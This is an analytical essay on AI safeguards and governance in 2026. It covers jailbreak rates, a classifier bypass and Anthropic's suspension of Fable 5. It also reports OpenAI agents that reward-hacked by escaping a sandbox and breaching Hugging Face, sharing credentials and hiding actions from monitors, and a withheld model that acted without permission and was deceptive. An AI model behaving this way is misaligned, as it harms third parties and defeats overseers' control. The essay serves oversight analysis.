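Now suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share. The combined rate is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times worse, even though each layer still misses only 1 attempt in 100. Making one layer ten times better against all other attempts would improve the combined rate by less than 0.1 percent. A developer in this position should look for shared weaknesses before it improves any single layer.

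Anthropic found a weakness of this kind in its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. It also switched off the logging, so nobody reviewed what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but much of that screening was too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker.

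Anthropic later had a model search every message sent in that period. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that could not be traced to Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the outcome, though staff read few conversations that the model had not flagged. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak. Testers who attacked the classifiers for thousands of hours would not discover a route where the classifiers never run.

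Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Attempts | Independent layers (p = 1 in a million) | Shared weakness (p = 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | almost certain |

Measured rates can be much higher. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, showed in December 2026 that a single jailbreak attempt got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological ones. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed is 51 percent for chemical weapons and 77 percent for biological ones.

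However, real attempts are not independent. According to the tracker, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in public red-teaming, and 2.8 percent of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same 2.8 percent chance, almost anyone who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once. The average participant sent over 1,200, yet only about a quarter of participants ever succeeded. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must also vary a great deal. Using an average p in the formula therefore overstates the danger from most people and understates it from the few who are skilled.

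Banning accounts limits k. If p is 1 in 1,000 and each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting the account banned, the attacker has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before the ban, compared with 63 percent over 1,000 attempts without bans. With 50 accounts, the chance rises to about 39 percent. Bans are therefore much more useful if the company also makes new accounts hard to get, or recognises when one person is using several.

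### What tests of the classifiers found

Anthropic has published its most detailed results for classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs.

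Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the separation, because some answers look harmless to a classifier that cannot see the question. They replaced the pair with a classifier that reads both together. To save money, they then added a cheaper classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. Paid testers looked for high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

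| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries by testers | Jailbreaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheap screen, then stronger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The improvement is plausible, but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

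The final system uses a simple probe of the model's internal activity as the first screen. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05 percent of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier in the second row. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the version in the last row. At a flag rate of 0.05 percent, a service handling a billion exchanges a day would still stop 500,000 of them, most presumably innocent.

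A classifier can also reduce the harm from attacks that get past it, because attackers often avoid detection by making the model work in awkward ways that lower the quality of its answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one and 32 percent under the other. They warn that this difference suggests attackers could find methods that reduce quality less.

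In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI also tested Fable 5, running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of spending.

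This is strong evidence that some safeguards are far better than others, but much weaker evidence that the best ones will hold. By the rule of three, 1,000 random attacks without a success are still consistent with a success rate as high as 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI also used only publicly documented techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had passed, to help with cyberattacks.

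The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

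Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the successor's cybersecurity safeguards block 60 percent fewer harmless requests. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change, since Anthropic now allows the model to search for vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to produce in June would therefore be allowed from its successor.

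### The suspension as a limit on duration

Anthropic shut off the models within hours of the order, about three days after launch, whereas OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took a day to complete. Anthropic also had less to do, because Opus 4.8 and its other models were already running and stayed available.

How long a failure lasts usually depends more on how quickly someone notices it than on how long the fix takes. The August risk report describes contractors who exploited a flaw to access several models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Fable 5's jailbreak came to light sooner because capable researchers were looking for one and reported it. Even so, three days would have been long enough for an attacker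 to find a serious vulnerability and keep the details.

Legitimate users lost the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic put their number in the hundreds of millions. The Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws, lost it for at least two weeks, so the order also slowed defensive work.

The directive restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic could not check users' passports, so everyone lost access. Even with passport checks, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French accountant could not. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the directive, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let Americans keep access next time but would do little to separate attackers from other users. A restriction on tasks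 would have been better targeted. Anthropic could have sent every request about hacking to Opus 4.8 until it had a fix, and left Fable 5 available for everything else.

Whether the suspension was worthwhile depends on how much risk it removed. Suppose, for illustration, that it cost $500 million and that the worst plausible attack would have cost $100 billion. The suspension would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that attack by more than 0.5 percentage points, so when a risk is fat-tailed, even a small reduction in its probability can justify an expensive suspension. But if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, as Anthropic maintains, suspending Fable 5 removed almost none of the risk, however bad the attack would have been.

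Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so treating one as grounds for a recall would halt nearly all new releases. This objection is convincing against a rule that covers any jailbreak of any model, but less so against a rule limited to models with exceptional hacking skills, where a narrow jailbreak may lead to a much broader one. Nobody outside the government could tell which rule it was applying. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

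According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. Anthropic has also promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards so they can look for such problems before a launch.

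### Models with published weights

Suspension was possible only because Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Kimi K2.7, by contrast, has published weights. If a government ordered its developer to withdraw the model, the developer could close its own service and remove the download page, but existing copies would still work.

Most of the layers disappear too. Someone who runs a private copy doesn't have to use the developer's classifiers, open an account or be monitored. The refusal training stays in the weights, but the user can remove it by retraining the model. In the earlier example, an attacker would face one layer that misses 1 attempt in 100 instead of three that together miss 1 in a million, and nobody could ban the attacker for trying again. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article on Gray Swan's results,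 reports that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, even with their refusal training intact.

Publishing a model's weights has benefits, such as letting researchers study the model and defenders use it without a company's permission. But the developer has to limit the worst misuse beforehand, by leaving dangerous abilities out of the model or withholding the weights.

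### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the June jailbreak was. When the controls ended, Anthropic called for a common scale and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In July it published an early version with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on four scores:

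- how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find or obtain the technique

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a single critical flaw in very widely used software. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last, which suits a fat-tailed risk better than evenly spaced levels would, but the draft doesn't give the exact multiple. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

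In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The framework uses nearly the same four scores, each from 0 to 3. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. An agreed rating would let a company and a government judge a jailbreak on the same scale, but they would still have to decide which rating justifies switching off a model.

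Both scales measure a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably also score zero, if Anthropic's account of the report is correct.

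Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it can hide a growing danger. When one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers gain new abilities, and a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a better-protected model then gets a lower score. Each developer could correctly rate its own jailbreaks as minor while the harm that attackers can do with all the models keeps increasing.

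## OpenAI's Astra models: a breach before launch, a staged release and a model held back

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped an isolated computer environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Staged rollouts and restricted releases don't protect against such an event, because they begin only when a company gives a model to customers.

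### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on July 21. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well models build exploits. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. Some of the exercises were impossible to solve. The models guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions and broke in to get them. This was reward hacking, like the calculator hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1, but this time it involved breaking into another company's servers.

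An internal research prototype carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part. Both ran as agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, and the agents left each other messages sharing what they had discovered. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

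The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how long the trouble had been building:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some instances |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
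| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI gets a new alert about strange activity in its systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its alert with the attack and begins containment |

The agents had been back on the internet for 12 days when OpenAI began to contain them. By then Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers, ending the worst of it before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. That is partly hindsight, because staff traced odd network activity on June 27 to a hacking test, where such activity is expected. But it makes sense to stop a test like this first and investigate afterwards, since stopping it would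 have meant losing one evaluation run, while letting the agents carry on could do far more damage.

The reported damage was far below any legal definition of a catastrophe, but OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The damage stayed small mainly because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, not because any of OpenAI's controls limited it. Agents with the same access and a different goal might have deleted data or tampered with files that many companies download.

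Exposure in the breach was the number of systems the agents could reach, whereas for the GPT-4o update it was the number of people using the model. Once the agents were online, the number of systems they could reach was practically unlimited.

A model can be more dangerous during testing than after launch, because its safety training may be unfinished and its safeguards may be off. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This suggests that a customer would have been much less likely to see such behaviour. But much heavier use after launch could cancel out the reduction.

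According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic said so in July.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI described its first response to the breach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Right after the breach, it stopped its most capable models from doing research work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

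In the meantime, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that breaking through any single barrier should not be enough to reach the internet. Fable 5's layers of safeguards rely on the same principle, and in both cases nobody can be sure that the layers fail independently.

On September 20, another agent gained internet access while OpenAI was training it to find obscure information offline. When its searches failed, it probed the restrictions and found a gap. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the agent sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

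The harm was trivial, but the incident contradicted OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe enough to run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that the argument rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false, but the second held. OpenAI stopped that run for good and then paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for all its most capable models.

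During the 11-day halt, OpenAI had teams of agents probe its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's services. These let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and said that no route had let agents easily get online while hiding from its monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the web's software, so the search also helped people outside OpenAI.

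These results can support either side. OpenAI found the flaws before its models could use them in training, which is what the pause was for. But several were in systems it had spent two months hardening. Li and colleagues borrowed from field biology the reasoning that if a search keeps turning up new species, there are probably more to find. The same reasoning suggests that OpenAI has not found all the flaws.

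OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Agents instead browse stored web pages offline, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This makes training less realistic for models that will later work on the live web, and it also limits what an escaped agent can reach, whatever it tries. OpenAI says the restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

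### Monitoring and the time it takes to stop a model

Monitoring can shorten the time a model spends misbehaving, but it does not prevent the misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test that involved tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, a considerable expense for a company whose costs are mostly computing.

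In August OpenAI also set targets for how quickly staff should react, and the September incident was the first public test of those targets. The incident times below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures.

| | Time until an alert | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| July breach, from July 8 | 11 days | about a day |
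| September incident | within 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Target since August | 30 minutes | 30 minutes, unless staff are sure the alarm is false |

Detection had improved greatly, and the September incident lasted about a hundredth as long as the agents had been online in July. Stopping the model was the weak part. A person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and nobody shut the run down by hand until two hours after the target time.

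The extra two hours matter mainly if damage spreads rather than accumulating at a steady rate from almost nothing. Suppose a group of agents doubles the number of machines it controls every half hour. A stop 30 minutes after the alert allows one doubling, while a stop after 2.5 hours allows five and leaves the agents with 16 times as many machines as the earlier stop would. The July agents shared stolen credentials with each other, which gave them some of what such growth would require.

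By November OpenAI had built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works whether or not a researcher's own program has a stop function, and it also halts the models if the control itself goes down. This addresses the mechanical failure in September, but it does not help staff decide whether to stop a model, which took them much longer than 35 seconds and which they got wrong on June 27. The August rule is probably the more important change, because it requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false.

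If everyone meets the targets, a detected failure lasts about an hour. The July agents took roughly three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, so a one-hour limit would have stopped them long before the breach. It would do little against an agent that needs only a minute to send a stolen file elsewhere.

The targets also apply only to behaviour that the monitors detect. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into four Australian government websites without authorisation. The government learned of a June incident in September, through an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

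More capable models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model writing out its reasoning, including any plan to cheat. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) points to a real decline in how easily anyone can monitor the reasoning of Astra, which OpenAI released that September. If the decline continues, failures will take longer to detect while each one becomes able to do more harm.

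### How a model reached the top threshold and still launched

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had therefore already recognised in its policy that a model can be dangerous before launch.

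On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules.

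When the tail may be fat, it is sensible to act on a threshold once a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, that proof might have come from another breach. OpenAI already had some reason to worry, because a model from the same family, though with different later training, was among the agents that broke into its own systems on July 19.

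But a threshold can take effect only after someone has measured the model, and in July the measurement itself was dangerous. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how capable its prototype was, and the test environment was not secure enough for a model that capable. The obvious solution is to contain every model during such tests as if it had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI has moved in this direction by applying its strictest security to all cyber-related work, whichever model is involved.

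OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the August announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it is the company's first model at the Critical level and the most capable it had released broadly. Crossing the highest threshold therefore determined which safeguards OpenAI had to have in place before a general release, but did not rule one out.

The launch combined the approaches Anthropic had taken with Fable 5 and Mythos. OpenAI released Astra to everyone with safeguards, but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. Defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version has the same underlying abilities, so the most dangerous ones stay limited to a small number of people only as long as the safeguards hold.

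Some of the evidence for the launch is public. Astra's system card includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would take advantage of a planted weakness while struggling with a hard ExploitGym problem, a situation close to the one where the July models went wrong. These tests are relevant, but like the replays of coding work, they give little information about the worst thing Astra might do.

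### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. In some cases it acted without permission. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* relays reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

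Jain described a trade-off in how persistent a model should be. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is useless for long tasks, and GPT-6.1 gave up less easily than earlier models. But the persistence that helps a model work around a missing file can also lead it to work around a restriction. OpenAI also lists persistence over long tasks among the causes of the July breach. Training for persistence may therefore improve the average result while making the worst outcome worse, and users' ratings would mostly reflect the average.

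OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, not because it had reached a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level and still went on sale. Withholding GPT-6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes keeps the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to block launches over behavioural problems. The company also had a commercial reason to launch, since its developer conference was the next day.

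Withholding a model from the public limits customers' exposure to it but does not affect the risk inside the company, where the breaches of 2026 began. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally, although Jain said the company wants internal development to be safe too.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Most of what OpenAI has published about its current standard describes a procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards. This gives the company two chances to stop before customers are involved, and employee use is itself a small staged rollout. Employee use is also riskier than it sounds, because the models employees use can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's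 source code.

Outsiders cannot learn from the procedure how much more honest GPT-6.2 had to be than GPT-6.1, or how often it may still exceed its instructions. Nor can they learn this from Gray Swan's measured jailbreak rates for GPT-6.2, since a model can resist jailbreaks well and still mislead an ordinary user about what it did.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic has relied more on its leaders' discretion. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause without waiting for competitors to do the same. The Center for AI Safety cited this in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

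Less than two weeks later, Anthropic paused anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted these decisions, whereas OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed escapes.

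Acting before an incident is better than acting after one, particularly if the first incident might be very large. But the public can't count on a pause that depends on the judgment of one company's leaders in a particular month. OpenAI's written policy at least partly required its slowdown of Astra. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. This may be partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as does work at other companies.

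A three-day delay has almost no value in itself. As an illustration, suppose that dangerous capabilities, once they exist, bring a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. Postponing them by three days avoids a risk of about 0.008 percent. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve its safeguards enough to cut the yearly risk by a tenth, it avoids 0.1 percent in the first year alone, about 12 times as much. The case for the pause therefore depends almost entirely on what the company gets done during it.

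The halt on general releases keeps new models away from attackers while it lasts, but Anthropic's staff can still use them, and an escape like OpenAI's in July would remain possible.

### Whether companies can judge their own tails

In nearly all of these cases, the company that would profit from going ahead also decided whether it was safe to do so. Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies commonly include conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. A policy with these provisions does not by itself give anyone the power to enforce it.

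Critics can object that "sufficiently minimized" has no number attached. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means an expected loss of $100 million a year, and a chance of 1 in a million means $100,000. A reasonable person could call either risk "sufficiently minimized". By comparison, aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

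However, a number would not help much if nobody could check it. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than one in a billion would take three billion tasks without a failure. OpenAI's replay for Astra had about 54,000. The tasks would also have to resemble whatever situation causes the disaster. A company required to state such a figure would probably get it by multiplying guesses.

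Safety cases are a partial solution. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document their safety argument before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. According to the paper, these arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. They are still useful. In September OpenAI stopped training because it could say exactly which of its assumptions had failed. If it had had only a general sense that the risk was low, it might have treated 20 questions to a chatbot as a curiosity.

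Competition makes honest judgment harder. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a disadvantage, and that it had to decide on them without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

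The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. Companies that measured their own models against a shared limit would still be almost as tempted to skew the results in their favor.

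OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards now, with or without government support, and push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, is among those who think companies should be left to manage the risk themselves, and he says the warnings are turning into a panic. Some opponents of a slowdown argue that restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

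The best evidence for leaving the decision to the companies is that they have stopped several times even though it set them back. OpenAI gave up a flagship release and 11 days of frontier training. But the public mostly hears about the occasions when a company decides to stop. If OpenAI had narrowly approved a model that it should have withheld, nobody outside the company would know until something went wrong, which might take years when the risk is fat-tailed.

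Outside evaluators can fill some of this gap. After the July breach, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, assessed the models' behaviour. In a separate pilot review, they found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. This mattered because the limits on duration all depend on monitoring, and OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed the weakness. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, and they cannot stop a launch.

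After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the gap and quickly resume training. The later red-teaming and the ban on live internet access suggest that OpenAI did more than patch the gap, but it decided by itself that 11 days had been enough.

Courts may end up with some of this authority. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply before the trial is over, in the state's case against OpenAI. One of his demands was that OpenAI develop no new models without additional safeguards. Unlike an evaluator's report, such an order would be binding. But a judge who granted it would have to decide which safeguards were sufficient and, like OpenAI, would have no agreed number to go by.
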